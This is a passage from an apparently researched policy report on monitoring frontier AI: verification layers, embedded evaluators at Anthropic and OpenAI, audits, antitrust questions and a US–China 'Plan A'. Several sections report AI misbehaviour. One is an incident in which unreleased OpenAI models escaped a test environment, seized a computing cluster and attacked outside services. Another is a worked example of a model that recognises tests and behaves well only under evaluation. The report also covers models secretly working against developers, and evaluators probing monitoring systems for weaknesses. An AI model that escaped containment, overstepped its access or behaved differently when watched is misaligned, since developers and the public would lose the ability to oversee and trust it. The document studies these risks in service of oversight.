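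| **Mutually verified data centre** | A proposal | Agreed hardware, a site and a government willing to pay |
| **Glass Perimeter** | A draft design | A full prototype and a version for training |

There are also no reliable prices for the special equipment. The $150 million in the sampling example covers only chips, not the building, the staff, the sensors or the cost to developers of changing how they work.

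Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions, so that their conclusions would survive changes in technology and politics:

- Developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of compute produces much more capable AI.
- Armies, intelligence agencies and other secretive institutions will use AI for sensitive work.
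- Future treaties may have to regulate even that sensitive work in detail.

They then judged which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Example | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer knowledge** | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
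| **Transfer resources** | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| **Pool resources** | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| **Prepare for emergencies** | Detect and respond to an emergency in a computer system | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate data centres** | Set rules for what they compute | No | Yes |
| **Regulate weapons** | Set rules for weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

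The political limitation in the first two rows is that the country sharing its knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the other country will misuse them. Weapons remain hard to check because they move around and their owners keep them secret.

The row on data centres matters most for monitoring frontier development. White House adviser David Sacks has used the current state of the technology to argue against any agreement with China. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues agree that rules on computation, at least, can't be verified today. But they disagree that the problem is permanent, and point out that the internet already depends on cryptography to verify huge numbers of messages between strangers.

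Their "yes" is a judgement by specialists, not the result of a trial. It also assumes five years of serious effort by governments and companies, counted from when that effort begins. The last two assumptions are probably the hardest to satisfy. An American general would have to accept Chinese-approved devices beside computers doing military work, or show by other means that those computers were not training a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would make such cases rarer.

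### Six layers instead of one perfect check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker and colleagues, proposes combining six layers of verification because the individual tools are imperfect. The first uses security features built into AI chips, such as signed certificates describing their work. The second and third use separate devices attached to the chips. Options include network taps and analogue sensors, which measure physical signals such as power. The last three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

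Several weak layers can make a strong system if they fail for different reasons. If each of the six layers independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.7^6). That is enough to deter cheating for the very large prize in the earlier game.

The layers are unlikely to be fully independent. An undeclared data centre has no attached devices, and the verifier receives no reports from its chips. Only the three layers that depend on people would remain, and together they would have a 66 per cent chance of detecting cheating. That would deter cheating for an ordinary prize but not for the very large one. The case for paying and protecting whistleblowers is therefore strongest where the technical methods can't detect cheating.

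Rivals would also have to believe the results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls on scientists in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to treat verifiable safety as shared scientific work. These scientists could decide which abilities to test, what evidence to demand before deployment and how to run independent checks without exposing weights or trade secrets. Dong adds that it would be naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology completely.

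Some of the research has begun. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors. Shih and colleagues want more research that both countries can trust, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. A similar joint trial could start with a few hundred ordinary chips and an already public model.

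## Observers inside AI companies

Sensors and inspectors in a data centre can measure how much computing a developer does, but not how quickly its researchers are learning to make better use of it. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this inside Anthropic, which gave it data on training, computing and unreleased models and let it interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

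METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though this number is also very uncertain. An inspector who only counted chips would have missed the change.

People testing public models could have missed the acceleration too. The think tank IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent tests in August showed no recent acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure on Anthropic's index was 1.9, because it included models that the company had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared could explain the results from public models alone. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder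 to defend.

Better methods shorten a forbidden training run just as extra chips do, so a rival needs to know about them to judge how fast it must react. An observer inside the company can warn outside inspectors that their timetable has become too slow.

### Disclosing how much research AI does

IFP recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated AI research, and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage those risks. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

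If AI speeds up half of all research work, measured by time spent, by a factor of 12 and leaves the other half unchanged, the work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 times as long as before. Research is then only about 1.8 times as fast overall, but a company could truthfully report either 12 or 1.8 as its speedup from AI.

Companies can also draw conclusions that such figures don't support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR criticised the sample size and questions of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged Anthropic's next report, in August, more favourably, agreeing that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in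 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without outside reviewers who had seen the private data, the public would have had only Anthropic's judgement of whether its models had crossed that threshold.

### Audits and levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to make such reviews routine. Auditors with secure access to private information would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could see how it allocates compute, read records of its decisions and interview staff. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

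| Level | What the audit offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| **AAL-2** | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
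| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

AAL-2 might satisfy an insurer or a large customer. But a rival government has to consider that the company and its home state might be deceiving it together, so it would want AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. For now, audits can support an agreement between the United States and China only alongside evidence from other sources.

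Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. This is a good argument for keeping evaluators on site, since someone has to notice the change.

### What METR could ask and publish

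For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm intentionally. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which of their non-public evidence METR could publish, but METR kept editorial control. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

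The rules still limited what METR could learn. A staff member who worked on the report explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have uncovered a problem nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could see all the evidence, and when they discussed it with others, they heard objections and ideas they had not considered.

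METR's next major inquiry followed an accident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reconstructed the models' behaviour from OpenAI's records and published their findings in August. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit.

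OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that they had feared discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement while drafting and editing.

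The inquiry shows that outsiders can reconstruct such an event if the company keeps good records and cooperates. A company with something to hide could have left gaps in the account. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce records, which METR could only request.

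### The September pledges

In his September essay, Amodei promised embedded evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The one-page accord does not specify how the auditor should work, what it may see or who appoints it.

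The companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate these terms themselves. Two unnamed people told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
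|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| **Subject** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| **Access to staff** | Staff may share information as they would with colleagues | Mainly approved employees, with no access to Slack |
| **Publication** | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and at least one assessor may not publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or the assessor can prove it independently |

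Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The last exclusion could matter, because some risks depend on how a model is built. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names other evaluators, which have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish.

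OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own safety tests. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI concedes is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

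These projects are useful, but none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), asking readers to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. As of early December, Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one team, while OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge Altman made.

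### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to request and which official answers are incomplete. Their willingness to talk depends on what happens to those who do. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the researchers did break OpenAI's rules, other employees may have concluded that talking to evaluators is risky.

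More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that calls for protection from retaliation, and IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers. In an international arrangement, the law would also have to name someone to whom employees can safely report. An engineer who reported a secret training run directly to a foreign inspector could be prosecuted for revealing trade secrets or spying. The engineer could report to a national regulator instead, but that would fail if the government was protecting the company. Both countries could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance on an international office that employees may legally contact.

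### What capability tests prove

Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or tasks and studying what it does. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators asked in the wrong way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

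The problem gets worse if a model can recognise a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves well in them. It will misbehave in only one test in 1,000, and has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. An evaluator who took 300 passes at face value would be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves less than 1 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

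Adding more tests of the same kind helps little. Records of the model's ordinary work are better evidence, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Apollo will use such records at OpenAI to check the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. Evaluators can also attack the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses. Both methods require access to the company, which a foreign tester with only the released model lacks.

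### What Chinese regulators can see

China's rules give its regulators legal powers that American evaluators lack. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, officials can inspect training data and algorithms, and some companies must pass a security assessment before launch. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that these duties apply to companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China. They could therefore exclude a model that a developer uses only for its own research, and publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service.

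China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers more of the development process. It warns of models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. However, it is guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to ongoing access.

American evaluators may see more of a company's daily research than Chinese officials, who can demand access but are not routinely in the laboratory while a model is being trained. The Americans, however, can enter only if the company invites them. Neither country can currently rely much on the other's system. To produce comparable evidence, the United States would have to make access compulsory and China would have to extend its inspections to internal models.

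### Who pays, who chooses and who would believe the result

Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, a standard Accenture would not meet.

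METR takes no payment for its assessments, so it has no fee to lose, but a company could still refuse to invite it back. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens, which amount to free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. The worry that the Hugging Face investigators described was not about money.

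Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public body to supervise the auditors. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make the auditors less dependent on the companies. For example, every developer could pay into a common fund while the public body assigns the auditors, so that a company couldn't punish a critical auditor by hiring another.

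A foreign government would still have reasons to doubt the evaluators' reports. The American evaluators might be honest but have seen only what the company showed them, or the American government might have pressed them to leave something out. If embedded evaluators would discover and report 90 per cent of breaches, but the Chinese government would believe and act on only half of their reports, the effective chance of detection is 45 per cent. That is enough to deter cheating for the ordinary prize in the earlier game but far too low for the very large one.

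Findings are easier to believe when they embarrass the host company, as with METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. That evidence is still ambiguous, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may please investors even if it worries regulators. Each country could instead check the methods, funding and records of refused requests of the other's evaluators, much as the proposed International AI Organization would examine regulators.

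### Total transparency or confidential access

The METR staff member who described the limits of the Frontier Risk Report would prefer total research transparency, an idea taken from Plan A. Under this system, everyone could see almost everything that a researcher at one company can see, such as training code and experimental results. Outsiders could also run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain protected.

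Scientists would no longer have to know in advance which question to ask, or justify it to a company's lawyers. Researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive to find fault, could look at a developer's work to check whether the developer was following a rule. They could also look for signs that it had trained a model to serve someone's hidden interests. The same writer admits that the system would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. He or she expects governments will probably have to settle for auditing.

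The argument for confidential access is that some research is dangerous to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Although this argument also suits Anthropic commercially, it is plausible because, without limits on the pace of development, publishing a faster method would probably lead everyone to use it.

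The objection would be weaker if limits on pace were enforced, because a developer could learn the method but not freely use it at full scale. Total transparency therefore makes more sense as part of an agreement to slow down than as a way to monitor open competition. While companies still compete on research, confidential access is the better choice, provided that someone besides the evaluator can examine the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. In the United States, the recipient could be CAISI, the government's testing centre, for which IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. CAISI could then tell other governments whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions.

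## Trade secrets, competition law and the cost of being observed

Companies under observation fear that rivals will copy their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Observation can also weaken competition in the opposite way. If companies learn one another's plans, each may stop trying so hard to get ahead. The effect of releasing a fact depends on what rivals can do with it:

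- Rivals already know some facts, such as published prices, scores on public tests and the size of a data centre that satellites can see. Repeating these does little harm.
- Other facts help rivals copy, such as model weights, training code and unpublished research. Their release hurts the developer that paid for the work, and nobody can reverse it.
- Future prices, release dates and planned training runs help rivals coordinate. Releasing them may suit all the companies and hurt their customers.

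Facts become less sensitive with time, so an observer who waits can publish more. For example, a planned release date could help rivals coordinate in January, but by June everyone may know it.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

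If OpenAI and Google promised each other not to train a larger model for two years, a court would probably treat the agreement as an output restriction. The companies would have to persuade it to apply the rule of reason rather than condemn the agreement outright. Courts have sometimes applied that rule when an arrangement was unfamiliar or when the product could not exist without shared rules, as in college sport.

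Exchanging information can help companies collude even without a formal agreement, and Felstead names projected release dates and pricing plans as risky subjects. He expects less risk from sharing incident reports or testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this kind of testing in 2025, on models they had already released.

He also examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers stop work on similar models after one of them fails a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

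1. If each developer decides for itself, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
2. If the developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
3. Each developer could separately promise a shared auditor to pause whenever any of them fails. This may still work as a joint restriction, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
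4. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A nested arrangement can use the last route. An observer reports to a company's own government, which orders any pause, so the companies don't need an agreement with one another.

### Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions

Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The lightest is guidance on how officials intend to apply the law. Until December 2024, federal guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that officials presumed lawful. One covered partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and another covered research where at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one. The leading AI developers would probably fit neither, so Felstead suggests a new zone for safety research. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review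 letter, how it would respond to a particular plan. Neither guidance nor a letter prevents private plaintiffs from suing.

A safe harbour written into law offers more protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 directs courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. Partners who notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. However, the act does not protect agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses that companies agree through a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit.

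An exemption puts the conduct outside antitrust law. Congress created one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar one for risks from frontier models. This proposal, which Felstead favours, covers exchanges of information and assistance, so it might not cover a joint pause. Clear guidance would probably be enough for a shared observer. Companies would need an exemption mainly if they wanted to agree on the pace of development.

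### What Washington has done in 2026

In February, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, asked for comments on new guidelines, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked a panel of experts what the new version should cover.

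In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, as The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted.

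Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. His department was reportedly considering guidance. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats, but Mondaq warns that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates.

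OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are compatible if companies can already discuss threats lawfully but fear that a joint slowdown would be illegal.

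US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cited a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, which lawmakers still hoped to amend in early December.

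The companies therefore appear to have no new legal protection yet. In November, most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

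The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to prove that there was an agreement. Public support for an essay does not commit anyone to a date or a limit, and Felstead notes that courts have not treated tacit coordination alone as a violation. But reports to a shared observer would create a written record of each company's plans, which future plaintiffs could try to obtain.

### The European position

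Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that the European Commission can pursue collusion without proving a formal agreement, because evidence of concerted practices or an exchange of information is enough. Companies reporting to a shared observer would therefore need to control who sees the reports, even if they have made no agreement with each other.

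A case against carmakers suggests where the limits on cooperation may lie. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI agreement on minimum safety tests would leave each company free to do more, but one that discouraged extra precautions would be much closer to what the carmakers did.

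Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they structure the talks carefully and do not hinder new competitors. The European Commission has shown no interest in negotiating a slowdown. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that companies had to prove their services were safe, that he knew of no approach from Anthropic about pacing, and that the Commission would not hold such bilateral talks anyway (Politis, *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*).

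### Five companies and one observer

Suppose five companies tell a shared observer each month how much compute they plan to use for their next frontier training run. In units of 10^27 FLOP, A plans 2.0, B 1.6, C 0.8, D 0.6 and E 0.5. The risks depend on what the observer releases:

| The observer releases | Help with copying | Help with coordinating | US legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every report** | Some, once the models are available | High | High |
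| **Only the total** | Little | Moderate | Lower |
| **An alert to the regulator when a company crosses a threshold** | Very little | Very little | Lowest, unless the companies have promised to pause together |

If the observer publishes every report, A learns that nobody plans to overtake it and may postpone its run to save money. Customers then wait longer for a better model, even though the companies haven't agreed to delay. If the companies did have a secret agreement, the reports would help them check that everyone was keeping it. The reports can also expose a company's more efficient methods. If D's finished model performs as well as B's, rivals learn that D needed less than half as much compute as B, and they may try to hire D's researchers.

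American courts have recently considered a similar arrangement for prices. In July, a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels that had allegedly given current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same software provider. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court considered claims that each casino knew its rivals were doing this and that the casinos largely followed the software's recommendations. A different appeals court rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. Mayer Brown concludes that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled non-public information from competitors.

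A shared AI observer would pool such information by design, so the casino cases are a warning. They do not settle the question, because the observer would not recommend a price or a training plan.

If the observer releases only the total, 5.5, A can subtract its own 2.0 and learn that the other four plan 3.5 between them, but not how much each one plans. If next month's total is 3.9, though, a company with good estimates of its rivals' plans could work out that B had cancelled, because no other combination of cancelled runs adds up to the 1.6 drop. The observer could reduce this risk by rounding the total and publishing it three months late, while still warning governments immediately about a breach.

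In the third version, the observer reports only when a company plans a run above 10^27 FLOP without having passed an agreed safety test, and it reports only to that company's regulator. If A and B have passed, their rivals learn nothing about the size or date of their runs. But if the limit had no exception for tested models, every company could infer from the observer's silence that no rival had reported a plan above the limit.

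A lack of alerts does not show whether the observer is doing its job. The regulators could test it by secretly arranging for a company to submit a false plan above the threshold. The legal risk would also rise if the companies had promised to pause after an alert, because that would resemble the scheme with a shared auditor.

### Whether observation protects the largest companies

Ferguson called the companies' requests "moat digging", meaning they would keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

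Cost is part of the problem because being observed can take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If evaluators, secure records and lawyers cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on observation, while one with $500 million spends 4 per cent. The laws in California and New York therefore limit some duties to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But startups dispute that revenue limits spare them the burden, as Frazier points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026).

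The chips for a frontier training run like Grok 4's would cost about $5 billion, 250 times the $20 million cost of observation in the example. If the rules applied only above a high compute threshold, the cost of observation alone would therefore exclude few newcomers.

Large companies could gain more by influencing the tests. AI Central argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can affect whether and when a competitor's model passes. A test designed around large companies' methods could also fail a safe model that works differently. Public regulators should therefore set the thresholds, and smaller developers should be able to challenge them.

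### Whether agreed pacing is a cartel

David Sacks has called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. The objection is strong when companies choose the pace privately, because they could save money on research while keeping their customers, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from caution.

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. His argument is convincing for faults that harm customers, who can switch to another supplier, but less so for a disaster that harms people who never bought the product. In that case, as in the earlier game, a company may rush even if it would prefer everyone to be careful.

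It is also unclear whether a court would accept safety as a defence. One of the Chamber's experts argued that a Supreme Court decision, National Society of Professional Engineers, may prevent judges from weighing other benefits against harm to competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, disagrees and, according to Clubic, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, so the law protects them. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies would have faced less legal risk if they had emphasised shared safety procedures, with slower releases only as a consequence.

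The companies can avoid most of this dispute by letting governments set the pace of development. If they coordinate, Felstead's conditions would make abuse harder, especially if an embedded evaluator could see whether the paused developers were doing the safety work that justified the pause.

### Leaks, followers and the distillation dispute

Each additional person with access to secrets could leak them. If each of 50 inspectors has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99^50). For a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the chance is about 6 per cent. Developers already take this risk with their own employees, but a foreign inspector may be working for an intelligence service. A lawsuit over stolen trade secrets would be of little use against a foreign government, and a competitor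 that had learned the secrets would still know them afterwards.

Inspectors can reduce the risk to trade secrets by seeing less, as they do when they follow agreed routes through centrifuge halls or visit chemical plants under managed access. Privacy-preserving checks could reduce it further by showing inspectors only whether the developer passed. None of these methods removes the risk entirely, so the most valuable secrets should stay with the developer unless a check requires them.

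Followers can also catch up without an inspector's help, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the accusation "groundless".

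Distillation uses answers that companies already sell to customers, so keeping inspectors out would not stop it. But the dispute shows why leakage worries governments as well as companies. In the earlier example, an eight-month lead gave a group of countries four months for extra caution. If leaked knowledge brought the follower three months closer, the group would have only one month for extra caution. China also has a concern about secrecy. It objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and it may see strict secrecy about American methods as one of them.

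Distillation also makes monitoring less accurate. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's outputs may need less compute to reach the same ability, so a government that judged the developer by its chips would underestimate what its model can do.

A neutral examiner might be able to test the accusation by comparing American companies' records of their models' answers with the Chinese companies' training data. A computer in a sealed room could run the search and release only the result. The search might miss answers that a developer had rewritten, and it could not easily show whether a developer had copied answers deliberately or collected them from text that others had posted online. The Chinese companies would also have to open their data to answer a charge that China rejects, and they could reasonably ask American developers to submit to the same test.

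## Plan A: each country governs its own companies and checks the other's

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed design so far for mutual checks between the United States and China. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it as the least bad plan it knows of, but does not predict that it will happen. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo that month, the group sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent.

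Under Plan A, each government would regulate its own companies, as in a nested arrangement, with no global regulator. But outsiders would see the companies' research directly instead of relying on a national regulator's verdict. Besides this monitoring, the governments would limit development.

### What the parties would agree

Kokotajlo gives four principles:

1. The parties prohibit intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Research continues at something closer to its historical pace.
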